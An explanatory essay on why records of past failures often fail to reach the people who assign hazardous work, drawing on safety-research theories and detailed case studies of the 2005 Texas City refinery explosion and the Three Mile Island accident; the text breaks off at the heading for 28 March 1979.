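# Whether failure records reach the people who assign dangerous work

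## What it takes for a failure record to reach the person assigning the work

In industries where a mistake can kill many people, investigators often find after an accident that somebody in the organisation already knew about the fault behind it. *Managing information* (Anderson, 2010), an article for British safety practitioners, describes this pattern at the London Underground, a children's heart unit and NASA. In each case, the information either did not reach the people who could have acted on it, or they did nothing with it. Sociologists and safety researchers have been trying since the 1970s to explain why this happens.

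In March 1987 the car ferry Herald of Free Enterprise left the Belgian port of Zeebrugge with its bow door open and capsized, killing 193 passengers and crew. According to ESReDA's *Barriers to learning from incidents and accidents* (2015), guidelines from a European association of safety and reliability specialists, employees had complained on five earlier occasions about the ship sailing with its doors open. One had proposed lights on the bridge to show whether the doors were shut. The inquiry thought the disaster might well not have happened if anyone had seriously considered the proposal. Employees had reported the problem, but the officer who ordered the ship to sea still had no indicator light to check.

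The assigner is whoever decides that a given worker, machine or AI system will do a given task, or that work will start or resume. A failure record is what people have written down or know about the past failures, near misses, failed tests and hazards of a person, machine, task or AI system. A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not. The ferry had at least two assigners, the officer on the bridge and the managers ashore who decided how the company's ships would be fitted out. The officer needed a lamp, while the managers needed to see five complaints together.

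Who holds a failure record depends mostly on what it is about. An employer, often a former one, holds a person's record, such as a driver's failed tests, and the person has good reason not to pass it on. A machine's record tends to stay in the maintenance log, close to the people who use the machine, until the machine or the whole plant changes hands. The record of a task at one site, such as starting up a particular furnace, is in the shift logs and the memories of the last crew to do it. Passing that record on depends on the handover, when one shift, crew or team gives information and responsibility to the next.

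Failure records are harder to get to the person assigning the work when a product is used at many sites, because each user sees only a failure or two, and often only the manufacturer or a regulator can see the pattern. Choo (2008), in *Organizational disasters*, describes the case of Vioxx, an arthritis drug. A trial by its maker, Merck, published in 2000, showed that patients on Vioxx were four times as likely to have a heart attack or stroke as patients on a rival drug, naproxen. Merck attributed the difference to a protective effect of naproxen. More than 80 million patients had taken Vioxx by the time Merck withdrew it in 2004. Any doctor could have read the trial in a leading medical journal, so the problem was how to interpret the results, and Merck, which had the most data, also had the most to lose. An AI model that thousands of companies use poses the same kind of problem.

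### Seven steps and their arithmetic

Between a failure and the next assignment, seven things have to happen.

1. Someone notices the failure. A near miss that looks like an ordinary bad day leaves nothing to report.
2. Someone writes it down. ESReDA lists reasons why people don't: fear of blame, forms to fill in after hours, bonuses for accident-free months, and the feeling that reports vanish into a black hole.
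3. The organisation keeps it. Plants change owners and the design records stay behind; experienced staff retire. Some companies' lawyers even advise against an incident database, because the police may seize it after an accident and use it to show that managers knew.
4. Someone sends it to the people who need it. Messages can soften on the way up the management chain until little of the warning remains.
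5. The assigner finds it, in time for the decision. Staff at some sites think of the database as a cemetery for reports.
6. The assigner understands what it means for the job in hand. Pieces of insulating foam had broken off the space shuttle's fuel tank on earlier flights without serious harm, and NASA came to regard this as normal. In 2003 foam damaged the heat shield of the shuttle Columbia, which broke up on re-entry with seven people aboard.
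7. The assigner acts on it. Before the train collision at Paddington in London in 1999, a manager at a train company asked the company in charge of the track to do something about drivers passing red signals in the area. It replied and working groups met, but little changed.

Even if nine records in ten get through each of the seven steps, only about 48% (0.9⁷) reach the person assigning the work. Making one step perfect raises that only to about 53% (0.9⁶). For nine records in ten to arrive, each step would have to work about 98.5% of the time.

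Real steps are not independent, though. Multiplying the rates is still exact if each 90% is the share that passes among the records that reached that step. If an auditor instead checks each step separately across all records, the result is a guess. The true figure could be anywhere from 30%, if every step loses a different tenth of the records, to 90%, if every step loses the same tenth.

Losses are probably concentrated at certain sites, because a site that is bad at writing things down is likely to be bad at finding them too. Suppose half the records come from a good site, where each step works 99% of the time, and half from a poor one, where each step works 81% of the time. The average is still 90% at every step, but 93% of records get through at the good site and 23% at the poor one, or 58% overall. An auditor who saw only the averages would miss that the poor site loses more than three-quarters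 of its records.

News of a failure is also more likely to reach the person assigning the work when it passes through fewer steps. A supervisor who saw a pump fail last week can decide whether to run it again without consulting a database. After she changes shift, her replacement needs another way to learn about the failure.

### Four accounts of where information stops

The British sociologist Barry Turner gave the earliest of the well-known accounts. In *The Organizational and Interorganizational Development of Disasters*, Turner (1976) examined the public inquiries into three disasters. According to Choo, he then analysed 84 British accident inquiry reports from an eleven-year period for his 1978 book *Man-Made Disasters*. His central idea is incubation, in which events that contradict an organisation's beliefs about its hazards build up for years before a disaster while people miss or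 misread them. Then something triggers the disaster, and these events become visible all at once. Tombs (1990), writing about the fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform, quotes Turner's formula that energy plus misinformation equals disaster.

Two of Turner's cases show this misreading. In 1966 a heap of colliery waste slid onto the Welsh village of Aberfan and killed 144 people, most of them children. Waste heaps in South Wales had slid before, according to the American Geophysical Union's blog (AGU, 2016), and people outside the National Coal Board had foreseen the danger, but the Board assumed it knew better. At Hixon in Staffordshire in 1968, the hauliers of a long, slow load worried about electricity arcing from the overhead wire at a level crossing and never considered that a train might arrive while the lorry was still on the track. Turner used the term "decoy" for a hazard that draws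 attention away from a worse one.

Turner also asked why people fail to use information they already have. Choo summarises his answers: the information was buried in irrelevant material, it arrived only at the moment of crisis, the recipient treated it as routine administration, or nobody could put the pieces together. If Turner is right, we would expect records to fail mainly at the noticing and understanding steps. Sending more reports would help little, because the recipients lack the context to make sense of them.

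Diane Vaughan, an American sociologist, instead located the blockage in the division of labour, which hides information without anyone concealing it. She calls this structural secrecy. Her case is the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart shortly after launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Rubber seals called O-rings had failed in cold weather in a joint of one of the booster rockets. The day before the launch, engineers at the contractor that built the boosters had argued against launching in the cold. A senior manager then asked one of the engineering managers to put on his "management hat", and the man changed his position, according to ESReDA's retelling of the memoir of Richard Feynman, a physicist on the presidential commission that investigated the accident.

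The commission found that the NASA officials who gave final approval for the launch did not know about this argument. According to Vaughan, nobody had to hide it from them. In her account, specialists knew the history of the joint in detail, but reviewers at each level passed a shorter account up to the next, and the top officials saw the joint as a problem the experts had already dealt with. In a passage reproduced in *Barry Turner*, a retrospective on Turner's work, she attributes the uneven spread of information at NASA to the agency's competitive environment, its structure and procedures, and the way regulators oversaw it. Feynman found a similar divide when he asked three engineers and a manager for the chance of losing a flight to engine failure. The engineers' answers ranged from 1 in 200 to 1 in 300, while the manager, when pressed, said 1 in 100,000.

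If Vaughan is right, a failure record loses detail each time one unit or level sends it to another. Punishing concealment would then achieve nothing, because nobody is concealing anything.

Ron Westrum, another American sociologist, sorted organisations into three types by how they treat the person who brings bad news. In a pathological organisation, people hoard information as a source of power and superiors punish the messenger. In a bureaucratic one, information stays within its department and its proper channel, and superiors don't punish the messenger but don't listen much either. In a generative one, managers look for bad news, train people to bring it, and inquire into failures. The typology implies that people in pathological organisations don't write failure records, while people in bureaucratic ones write them but don't send them to other departments.

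Cases of the first two types are easy to find. At Bristol Royal Infirmary, infants died after open-heart surgery at roughly twice the rate elsewhere in England in five of the seven years from 1988 to 1994. An anaesthetist took his concerns to the chief executive as early as 1990. Anderson reports that the hospital ignored people who raised concerns and allegedly threatened them. The ferry company, which did nothing about the lamps, looks more like a bureaucratic organisation. But these labels were applied after the outcomes were known. The typology explains something only if a researcher classifies the organisation before seeing what happens to its reports.

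James Reason, a British psychologist, saw the error of the person on the spot as the last of several causes of an accident. Earlier causes, such as poor design, gaps in supervision or shortfalls in training, can sit in a system for years before they combine with that error, and Choo quotes Reason's comparison of them to germs in a body. Reason's remedy is for the organisation to build an "informed culture", in which the people who manage and operate a system have current knowledge of the human, technical and organisational factors that decide whether it is safe. This depends above all on people reporting their own errors, which they will do only if they trust the organisation to distinguish an honest mistake from recklessness. For Reason, then, the writing step is the first one to examine, because the person who made an error usually knows most about it.

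These accounts are compatible, but they suggest different uses for a safety budget. Turner's favours bringing in outsiders who do not share the organisation's assumptions, Vaughan's favours work on the boundaries between units, and Reason's favours protecting people who report. None of them explains very well why a record can arrive intact and change nothing. In mid-1994, internal auditors at Barings, a London merchant bank, objected that its trader in Singapore, Nick Leeson, ran both the trading and the office that checked the trades. Choo notes that the chief executive of the investment bank, the finance director, the head of treasury and risk and the chief operating officer all saw the report. Nobody had separated the two jobs by February 1995, when about $1 billion in losses from unauthorised trading ruined the bank. Turner would class this as reluctance to fear the worst, but that label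 doesn't explain much. Experiments on how people react to near misses come closer to explaining such inaction.

### What the reviews have counted

There is plenty of theory about lost lessons but little data on how often they are lost. A project group of thirteen engineers, researchers and officials wrote the ESReDA guidelines from the literature and their own experience. The guidelines describe ten symptoms of failure to learn, from under-reporting to ritual box-ticking, but give no figures for how common each one is. The one firm figure they cite comes from a study of Swedish railways, which found that almost one in five recommendations by the accident investigation board led to no corrective action, mainly because the recipient felt it had no mandate to carry out the recommendation or because the wording was too vague. Roughly four in five did lead to some action, which is better than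 the more pessimistic theories would suggest, although some action is a weak test of whether an organisation has learned.

Drupsteen, Groeneweg and Zwetsloot (2013), in *Critical Steps in Learning From Incidents*, tried to find the weakest step in that process. They divided it into eleven steps in four stages: investigating the incident, planning a response, carrying it out, and evaluating whether it worked. They emailed a survey to the 2,200 members of the Dutch society of safety professionals and recruited more people through their own contacts. Of the 649 replies, 303 were complete and came from the seven sectors they had chosen, including chemicals, construction and transport. Respondents answered whether their organisation had a formal arrangement for each step and how well it worked in practice, then named the worst bottleneck.

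Evaluation came first, named by 20% of respondents, and incident reporting second, named by 19%. The reporting result seems odd because 98% of respondents said their organisation had a formal arrangement for reporting, the highest share for any step, and on average they rated how well it worked at 3.0 out of 4, against 2.3 for evaluation. Respondents may have named reporting because the other steps depend on it, since an incident has to be reported before anyone can analyse it. The result also suggests that having a reporting procedure is weak evidence that reports come in.

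The study's data do not support the conclusion by Drupsteen and colleagues that organisations use less than 10% of what they could learn. They got this figure (about 7.6%) by multiplying the shares of respondents who thought their organisation performed each stage well: 65% for investigating, 60% for planning, 51% for carrying out and 38% for evaluating. But each respondent was judging a whole organisation, and nobody followed any incident from one stage to the next. The ratings are also closely related, with a single underlying factor accounting for 70% of their variation in the study's own analysis, so multiplying them as if they were independent gives a result that is too low. The data show for certain only that no more than 38% of respondents thought all four stages went well. That is still a poor result, especially from people whose job is often to run the process.

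The same researchers visited three companies, each with at least 250 employees, read their incident documents and interviewed people from directors to shop-floor representatives. Planned actions got lost in what the researchers call an "enormous flow of actions" from analyses and audits. The companies seldom explained the reasons for a change outside the place where they made it, and did not apply the lesson to similar situations elsewhere. The researchers found no case of a company checking whether a remedy had prevented further incidents.

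None of the model's eleven steps has a person look up what went wrong last time before starting a job. Like most of the field, the model follows a lesson from the incident to the repair, on the assumption that a repaired system no longer needs the warning. It also covers only one organisation, so it leaves out failures at a supplier or a competitor. OSHwiki, the online encyclopedia of the EU's workplace safety agency, notes that researchers have written most about the analysis of incidents. Neither review gives a failure rate for the finding step, in which the person assigning the work consults the record.

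### Hindsight

Nearly all the cases above come from inquiries, whose investigators already know which warning mattered and can trace it back through the files. The people who originally received that warning got it along with many others, without knowing which would matter.

In the 1970s the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff showed how strongly knowing the outcome affects such judgements. He gave readers an account of an obscure nineteenth-century war, told some of them how it had ended, and asked how likely each possible ending had been. People tended to rate whichever ending they had heard as more likely, even when he asked them to answer as if they did not know it. Investigators are also prone to this hindsight bias. Turner warned against judging decision-makers too harshly on the basis of what was learned later.

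The warnings before the attacks of 11 September 2001 concerned different threats. In July of that year, an FBI agent in Phoenix wrote a memo about a possible effort by Bin Laden to send students to the United States for flight training. Choo also writes that American intelligence expected an attack overseas, and that FBI agents in Yemen received orders to leave the country because of a feared attack there. The Phoenix memo is now among the best-known warnings of the period, but the Yemen warnings would be the famous ones if that attack had happened.

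A record of past failures can also make a risk look smaller than it is. Anderson counts some 800 recorded fires on the London Underground before the one at King's Cross in 1987, which killed 31 people. In hindsight those fires look like warnings. To a manager in 1986, the fact that none had been a disaster on that scale was understandably reassuring, but the reassurance was mistaken. If each fire carries the same chance of becoming a disaster, 800 without one are statistically compatible with a risk as high as about 1 in 270 per fire (the upper end of a 95% confidence bound), which is not small for a railway that has fires every year. It is fair to judge the managers by the record they had at the time, which justified more worry than they showed but did not come close to showing that a disaster was certain.

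Inquiries are also limited because they examine only the systems that failed, not those with the same characteristics that didn't. The American sociologist Charles Perrow made this point in a passage that *Barry Turner* quotes. An inquiry can establish where one record stopped, but not how many similar records stopped at the same place in other companies with no harm done. It also cannot establish how often an assigner read such a record, called off the job and never learned whether the caution had been necessary.

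Downer (2010), in *Anatomy of a Disaster*, argues that some failures can't be foreseen, even in principle. His example is Aloha Airlines Flight 243, whose fuselage failed in 1988. Engineers rely on theories and tests that can be wrong even when nobody has been careless. He calls the resulting accidents epistemic accidents, and argues that there is no warning for an inquiry to find. His argument is weakest when the same failure has already happened and somebody recorded it, because the person assigning the work then needed only the report to know about the danger.

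## Texas City, 2005: earlier start-up problems and the supervisors of the next start-up

On 23 March 2005 an explosion at BP's oil refinery in Texas City, Texas, killed 15 people and injured 180. Workers were restarting part of a unit after a month of maintenance, and for more than three hours they pumped flammable liquid into a tall tower while none flowed out. The fullest account is *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007), the final report of the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates chemical accidents. The Board's investigators reviewed five years of computer data and found similar trouble in nearly every earlier start-up of the tower. This failure record concerned one task at one site, so it did not have to pass from one company to another. It was stored on the refinery's own network, where supervisors could have opened it.

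### The tower and the vent

The unit made ingredients for high-octane petrol. In one section, operators heated a petrol-like liquid called raffinate in a 52-metre tower, so that the lighter part rose as vapour and the heavier part collected at the bottom. The tower normally held about two metres of liquid, and a valve at the base let the heavy liquid out at the rate it collected. A level transmitter sent the height of the liquid to the control room, but it covered only a 1.5-metre band within the bottom 2.7 metres of the tower. Once the liquid rose above that band, operators could not tell how high it was.

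If the pressure rose too high, relief valves opened into a blowdown drum, a vessel with a stack open to the air. The drum could disperse a modest amount of vapour, but a large amount of liquid would fill it and spout from the top. A flare would have burned off the vapour safely, but neither BP nor Amoco, which owned the refinery until the two companies merged in 1999, had connected the system to a flare in the half-century since it was installed.

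Start-up is dangerous because people have to fill, heat and vent the equipment largely by hand while level, temperature and pressure change at once. In 1996 Amoco analysed 15 years of its own operations and concluded that incidents were ten times as likely during start-up as in normal running. The safety guidelines that BP took over from Amoco therefore called for experienced extra staff at every start-up.

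### Nineteen start-ups and eight releases

Operators started the tower 19 times between April 2000 and the explosion, including the start-up that ended in it. The written procedure required them to fill the tower to the midpoint of the level transmitter's range and let the outlet valve control the level automatically. In 15 of the 19 start-ups the liquid rose above the range, and in eight it stayed there for more than an hour. Pressure passed the alarm limit in 14. Operators kept both level and pressure within limits only once. BP investigated none of the 18 earlier start-ups, although in two of them the pressure probably opened the relief valves.

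Operators overfilled the tower because the level swung sharply during start-up, and if the tower ran empty, the loss of flow could damage the furnace. Across the 19 start-ups, the high-level alarm was active for more than 50 hours and the low-level alarm for about five. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board concluded that operators understood the danger of too little liquid but not of too much. The lessons veterans had passed on from past trouble were about the furnace. The risk to the furnace was a decoy in Turner's sense, because it drew attention away from the danger of overfilling.

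BP had software that recorded when a unit ran outside its limits and could report this to managers, but nobody ever switched on the reporting feature. Even if switched on, it would not have reported high liquid levels in this tower, because nobody had entered an upper limit for them. Engineers and supervisors told the investigators they had not known about the deviations.

The vent system had a longer history. The investigators documented eight serious releases from 1994 to 2004.

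| Date | What happened | What the company did |
|---|---|---|
| 12 February 1994 | Another tower in the unit overfilled; vapour came out of the stack | Safety investigation |
| 17 February 1994 | Leaking relief valves released vapour | Covered by the same investigation |
| 27 February 1994 | Relief valves opened five or six times in four hours | Logged an environmental event |
| 8 May 1995 | A vent valve on the raffinate tower stayed open for over 20 hours during a start-up | Environmental investigation |
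| 4 October 1998 | The stack caught fire in a storm | No investigation or database entry |
| 16 January 1999 | Liquid drained into the drum overflowed into the sewers; a vapour cloud formed | No incident report |
| 23 July 2000 | The stack caught fire and burned through five 12-hour shifts | No investigation or database entry |
| 25 March 2004 | Relief valves opened after a power failure; a vapour cloud formed | Logged an environmental event |

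The report gives inconsistent counts of how many of these the company investigated (none, two and three). Its detailed appendix supports a count of two safety investigations, and the count of three probably includes the 1995 environmental investigation.

The release of 12 February 1994 closely resembled the 2005 accident. A faulty transmitter stuck at 91% while liquid filled a 35-metre tower. Amoco's investigators listed nine actions, including two reviews of the blowdown system, but the superintendent responsible never signed off either review. The 1995 release came from the raffinate tower itself. Its investigators recommended that operators use the vent valve as little as possible, but did not mention the 1994 investigation. Amoco marked "open" and "closed" where the valve's chain hung down, and operators kept using the valve in most start-ups.

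Filing a release as an environmental event also changed what people recorded about it. According to the unit's logbook, the relief valves were open for 12 minutes during a 2004 release, but the environmental staff used 3.35 minutes in their calculation. They estimated that 4,015 pounds of hexane had been released, which was below the 5,000 pounds at which the company would have had to report it. At a steady flow, 12 minutes would have meant more than 14,000 pounds. The same staff calculated that a flare would have cut total emissions to under 150 pounds, but nobody followed this with a safety review.

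The investigators had to assemble the list from interviews, logbooks, environmental reports and fire department records. A supervisor preparing for a morning's work could not have done the same. Even the teams that periodically reviewed the unit's hazards left the 1994 releases out of their 1998 review and the 1999 release out of their 2003 review.

### The last day

The supervisors did know about several broken instruments. During the shutdown, operators reported that the level transmitter was inaccurate and that the sight glass, a window for checking the level by eye, was too dirty to read. Supervisors decided there was no time to repair the transmitter and postponed the repair until after the start-up. Operators also told a supervisor that a pressure control valve would not move. The supervisor did not write a work order and later signed a form stating that all control valves worked. On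 22 March an experienced day supervisor, whom the U.S. Chemical Safety Board calls Supervisor A, told technicians to stop checking the alarms because the unit was starting up. The start-up paperwork nevertheless had a supervisor's initials marking the checks as complete.

BP had a formal review for start-ups after maintenance, in which a technical team verified the equipment and senior managers signed the authorisation. Nobody carried it out, because the coordinator responsible did not know that it applied to this unit.

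At 2:15 a.m. on 23 March the night shift's lead operator, working from a small control room near the equipment, began filling the tower. One high-level alarm sounded at 3:09. A second alarm, set slightly higher, should have sounded soon afterwards but did not, and nobody noticed. The operator stopped filling when the transmitter read 99%. Investigators later calculated that the tower by then held four metres of liquid, well above the transmitter's range.

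He left about an hour before his shift ended, after briefly telling his supervisor and the operator in the central control room what he had done. He had not ticked off the completed steps in the procedure. The logbook entry read: "ISOM: Brought in some raff to unit, to pack raff with." (ISOM is the unit, raff is raffinate, and to pack equipment is to fill it.) The entry did not include the level, which equipment was full, or instructions for the next shift.

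The day operator at the control board spoke to his night counterpart, who had not filled the tower and could add little. The day operator concluded from the log that only the tower contained liquid, but the pipes and heat exchangers were also full. He knew from experience that the tower's level dropped as the other equipment filled, so a high reading did not worry him much.

Supervisor A, who had 20 years' experience of the unit, arrived more than an hour late and spoke to nobody from the night shift. Meanwhile, at the morning meeting, a second supervisor with no experience of the unit learned that the start-up could not go ahead because the storage tanks were thought to be full. The director running the shift left the meeting believing that the start-up would not happen. Nobody told the crew this, and Supervisor A told them to start. No manager above the frontline supervisors has acknowledged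 authorising the start-up.

Feed resumed at 9:51 with the outlet valve shut, because the board operator had understood from a hurried call that he should not send heavy raffinate to storage. The transmitter read 97%, which seemed normal to him; he could not recall a start-up with a level as low as 50%. At 10:47 Supervisor A left for a family emergency. Nobody with experience of the unit replaced him, and two technicians with that experience were working elsewhere in the refinery. The board operator, who had worked 12-hour shifts for 29 days in a row, was also running two other units.

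Over the next two hours the reading fell while the tower filled. The transmitter worked by buoyancy, and once liquid covered it completely, its reading depended on the liquid's density, which dropped as the liquid warmed. When the pressure rose at 12:41 p.m., the crew mistakenly blamed overheating at the bottom of the tower, a plausible explanation because it had happened in earlier start-ups, and opened the same chain-operated valve as in 1995. By 1:04 the liquid had reached 48 metres, but the transmitter showed 2.4 metres.

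Ten minutes later liquid spilled into the pipe at the top of the tower, and its weight forced the relief valves open. The liquid filled the drum and erupted from the stack. An idling pickup truck probably ignited the vapour. All 15 people killed were contractors who had no part in the start-up. They were in or near office trailers that BP had placed as close as 37 metres to the drum.

### What the injury rate left out

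Six days before the explosion, the head of the refinery wrote to its supervisors that the year's safety performance so far "may be the best ever". The figure managers watched was the number of recordable injuries per 100 full-time workers per year. In 2004 it was the lowest in the refinery's history and about a third of the sector average, although three workers died in accidents there that year. BP counted a death the same as any other recordable injury. A vapour cloud that drifts away without catching fire does not raise the rate, even if it could have killed many people. Managers can lower the rate by preventing common injuries such as falls and cuts, without repairing any relief valves.

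At the Chemical Safety Board's urging, BP appointed an eleven-member panel under James Baker, a former US secretary of state, to examine safety at its five American refineries. In a passage that Izundu quotes in the *Oil & Gas Journal*, the BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007) concluded that BP had taken falling injury rates as a sign that it was controlling the risk of fires, explosions and chemical releases. According to *Report details safety shortcomings at BP refineries*, in the trade magazine ISHN, BP had failed to learn from near misses at all five refineries. The panel was not asked to find the cause of the Texas City explosion, so its findings are more about the company than the accident.

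Better evidence that the injury rate affected a decision comes from inside BP. The company's vice-president for safety in refining told the U.S. Chemical Safety Board that executives had considered intervening further at Texas City but had not because injury rates had improved. Managers' bonuses also depended partly on injury figures. Consultants who surveyed the site shortly before the explosion found that managers attended closely to personal safety because it counted while they were in the job, whereas the effects of skimping on equipment might appear under a later manager.

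Some warnings did reach senior managers. In February 2005 visiting executives saw a presentation on the consultants' findings and the previous year's deaths. According to the site's business plan for 2005, someone would probably be killed at the refinery within 12 to 18 months, and staff were not reporting all incidents because they feared the consequences. So BP's leaders had grounds to think the refinery was dangerous, but those warnings did not identify this tower or its start-ups. BP's leaders had asked for a 25% cut in capital spending for 2005, and they reversed less than half of that cut after the head of the refinery objected.

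### Shift handover

Texas City had no rule on what one shift must tell the next, although BP's Grangemouth refinery in Scotland had studied the subject a decade earlier. Adamson, Lardner and Miller (1995), in *Safe Communication at Shift Handover*, compared Grangemouth's practice with a model drawn from psychology, accident reports and research in other hazardous plants. Operators wrote in blank lined notebooks, some at length and some hardly at all. They mostly recorded what had happened, and wrote little about what remained to be done and nothing about safety problems. The refinery worked with its operators to design a logbook with set headings for safety, maintenance, technical problems and outstanding work, and trained people in both giving and receiving the information. Afterwards the logs held more about faults and were easier to read.

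Amoco still owned the Texas City refinery when that study appeared, but BP then had six years to apply it there. Its training material recommended that supervisors overlap between shifts, but nobody enforced this.

The U.S. Chemical Safety Board draws similar advice from a research review for Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE). The outgoing and incoming workers should talk face to face, with a written log at hand, and the incoming worker should repeat the information back and ask questions. They need to take more care during a start-up, when their understandings of the plant's condition are more likely to differ. HSE's own guidance, *Shift handover*, advises managers to involve the staff concerned in any change to how handovers are done.

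Few studies have measured how much this helps. *Shift-Handover*, by Yokogawa, a maker of industrial control systems, cites a survey by the consultancy that helped with the Grangemouth study, in which operators reported a 71% improvement in the content of logbooks. It also cites a separate study, which found that structured logs improved recall by only 9%. These are a vendor's summaries, and neither figure measures accidents. Some hospital handover trials, by contrast, have counted harm to patients.

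With a structured log, the night operator at Texas City would probably have written down the level and the steps he had completed, but not the alarm's failure to sound, which he had not noticed. A shift handover is also not designed to pass on what happened in 18 earlier start-ups. Someone would have had to study the data over months to learn that.

### Would the record have stopped the start-up?

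BP's explanation concentrated on procedures and equipment. According to the Chemical Safety Board, the company emphasised in its *Fatal Accident Investigation Report* (2005) that following the procedures would have prevented the explosion. The Oil & Gas Journal's *BP issues recommendations to prevent recurrence of fatal explosion* (2006) lists four factors that BP considered critical: the escape of liquid, how staff carried out the start-up, the placing of the trailers and the design of the stack. All four matter, and the tower would almost certainly not have overflowed if the crew had opened the outlet valve as the procedure required, whatever anyone knew about earlier start-ups.

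Even if Supervisor A had received a one-page summary of the previous 18 start-ups that morning, it alone would probably not have stopped him. It would have shown that the level usually went too high and that nothing had exploded. Someone with his experience probably knew that already, and the level had never risen as far as it did that day. Eighteen start-ups without a disaster are compatible with a risk of up to about 15% per start-up (a 95% upper bound), but few supervisors would read the summary that way.

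The broken instruments were a better reason to stop. Henry Kister, an authority on distillation towers whom the U.S. Chemical Safety Board cites, advises against starting one without a reliable reading of the liquid level. Supervisors who could have delayed the start-up already knew that the transmitter needed repair and that nobody could read the sight glass, but they went ahead. They did not need an account of the 1994 overfilling to know that they should wait, though it might have shown them what a faulty transmitter could lead to.

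The history could have made more difference to earlier decisions. An engineer who saw how often the level went outside the transmitter's range could have proposed a taller gauge or a device that cut off the feed automatically. The people who placed the trailers could have used the list of vapour clouds near the ground to choose a safer site. A team filled in a hazard checklist for the first trailer without knowing how to do the required analysis, and nine more trailers arrived with no such review. Moving the trailers would have saved most or all of the 15 lives, even if the tower had still overflowed.

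The missing records explain less about why BP kept the stack. The Board argues that without data on repeated releases, BP could not conclude that the design was unsafe. But a company standard already required removing such stacks whenever a unit had major modifications, and federal safety inspectors had cited a similar one at the refinery as unsafe in 1992, though they later withdrew the citation in a settlement. In 2002 BP's engineers proposed connecting this stack to a flare, and the company chose a cheaper option. A list of eight releases would have strengthened the engineers' case, but the managers who decided against the flare had already heard the main argument for it.

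BP's point about procedures also depends partly on the missing history. Operators ignored the instruction to fill the tower halfway because the level swung too much for that to work, and the procedure didn't explain how to handle the swings. Managers certified the procedure as up to date every year, though they could have learned from the start-up data that operators were not following it, and why.

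In December 2005, nine months after the Texas City explosion, a distillation tower overfilled during a start-up at BP's refinery in Whiting, Indiana. A newly installed level transmitter had failed, and the outlet valve was closed. Flames shot out of two furnaces. By then BP had published its own report on Texas City. BP's investigators at Whiting recommended adding another level indicator and repairing two pressure gauges that had not been working.

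## Three Mile Island, 1979: a valve failure at another plant

BP could have told Whiting about Texas City internally, but in the American nuclear industry of the 1970s, a warning had to go from one electricity company to the manufacturer of its reactor, and then to the manufacturer's other customers. On 28 March 1979, a relief valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, operators cut back the emergency cooling, and part of the reactor core melted. Operators at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio had made the same mistake 18 months earlier. Engineers at Babcock & Wilcox (B&W), which had supplied both reactors, knew about the mistake, and two of them had asked the company to give its customers better instructions.

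### A stuck valve in Ohio

In both reactors, pumps circulated water through the core at a pressure high enough to stop it from boiling. A tall tank called the pressuriser, which held water with steam above it, controlled that pressure. Operators had no instrument that measured how much water covered the core, so they judged it from the water level in the pressuriser. This normally works, because a leak elsewhere in the circuit draws water out of the pressuriser and the level drops.

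The water level in the pressuriser does not show how much water is in the circuit when the leak is at the top of the pressuriser, where the relief valve is. If that valve sticks open, steam escapes and the pressure falls. Water near the core begins to boil, and the steam pushes water up into the pressuriser. The level there rises while the circuit as a whole is losing water.

Operators had also been trained not to fill the pressuriser completely, because without the steam cushion a small change in temperature can raise the pressure sharply and damage the pipes. As at Texas City, training for one danger had drawn their attention away from a worse one.

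On 24 September 1977 the relief valve at Davis-Besse stuck open, and the emergency pumps started automatically. Operators saw the water level in the pressuriser rise and stopped the pumps. After about 20 minutes they realised that the valve was open and closed a second valve behind it. The reactor was almost new and running at 9% of full power, so its core gave off little heat and was not damaged. Relief valves stuck open nine times at B&W plants before the accident at Three Mile Island. B&W did not inform its customers of these failures, and its training did not stress that a valve stuck open is a leak of cooling water.

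### The memos

B&W sent an engineer, Joseph Kelly, to find out what had happened. On 1 November 1977 he wrote to seven colleagues about the September event and another in October, when an operator at Davis-Besse had prevented the emergency pumps from starting. In a memo that was more a question than a warning, Kelly asked what guidance customers should have about when they could safely stop the pumps, and suggested some.

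Frank Walters, who worked in the department that advised customers, replied on 10 November. After speaking to the training staff, he thought the operators had responded correctly given how B&W had trained them. He was right about how they had been trained, but Kelly was objecting to the training itself. Walters also worried that Kelly's advice would lead operators to fill the pressuriser.

Bert Dunn, who managed the group that analysed emergency cooling, gave a stronger warning in a memo of 9 February 1978 to James Taylor, the manager of licensing. He wrote that if the reactor had been at full power, it was "quite possible, perhaps probable" that the core would have been uncovered and the fuel damaged. He asked for prompt action. A week later, after colleagues raised objections, he sent a revised rule that let operators stop the pumps once the water was well below its boiling point, and he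 believed this had settled the matter.

The customer department still had not sent the rule to any plant, because its staff remained concerned about filling the pressuriser. On 3 August 1978, almost six months after Dunn's first memo, Donald Hallman, a manager in the department, asked Bruce Karrasch to resolve the question. Karrasch managed the group responsible for how the plant's systems worked together. He treated the request as routine and passed it to his staff. Hallman's department asked again over the following months without getting a clear answer. By March 1979 B&W had neither adopted nor rejected Dunn's rule.

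President Carter appointed a commission under the mathematician John Kemeny to investigate the accident. It found that B&W and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the American regulator, had disregarded several warnings that operators needed clear instructions for such an event. "Disregarded" is a little unfair to some of the people at B&W, who read the memos and had a reasonable objection, since a full pressuriser can be dangerous. But nobody had the job of weighing one danger against the other by a fixed date. Vaughan's account fits only in part. B&W's division of labour delayed the warning, but the warning did not lose detail as it passed between departments. Hallman's department had Dunn's own memos, including the sentence about fuel damage.

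Three other people or groups had noticed parts of the same problem:

- Carlyle Michelson, an engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, a government-owned electricity company that had ordered B&W reactors, worked out on paper how the level in the pressuriser could mislead operators during a small leak. His analysis reached B&W, the NRC and the NRC's advisory committee on reactor safety more than a year after he began it but well before the accident.
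- Inside the NRC, Sanford Israel drafted and Thomas Novak signed a note in January 1978 about the chance that operators would misread the level and stop the pumps. It went to other NRC reviewers and not to the plants.
- James Creswell, an NRC inspector who covered Davis-Besse, pressed his superiors about the 1977 event and other troubles at the plant. In January 1979 he asked them to inform the boards that were considering licences for other B&W reactors. On 22 March, six days before the accident, he took his concerns to two of the NRC's commissioners.

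Creswell had to go to the top of the agency because his managers considered the matter closed. GAO's *Three Mile Island* (1980), a review by the US Congress's auditors of eight investigations of the accident, reports that the NRC had known about many of the deficiencies for some time. The NRC had considered most of them unimportant because its licensing and design strategy concentrated on the sudden rupture of a large pipe. A small leak seemed a lesser problem that the same equipment could handle.

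### 28 March 1979

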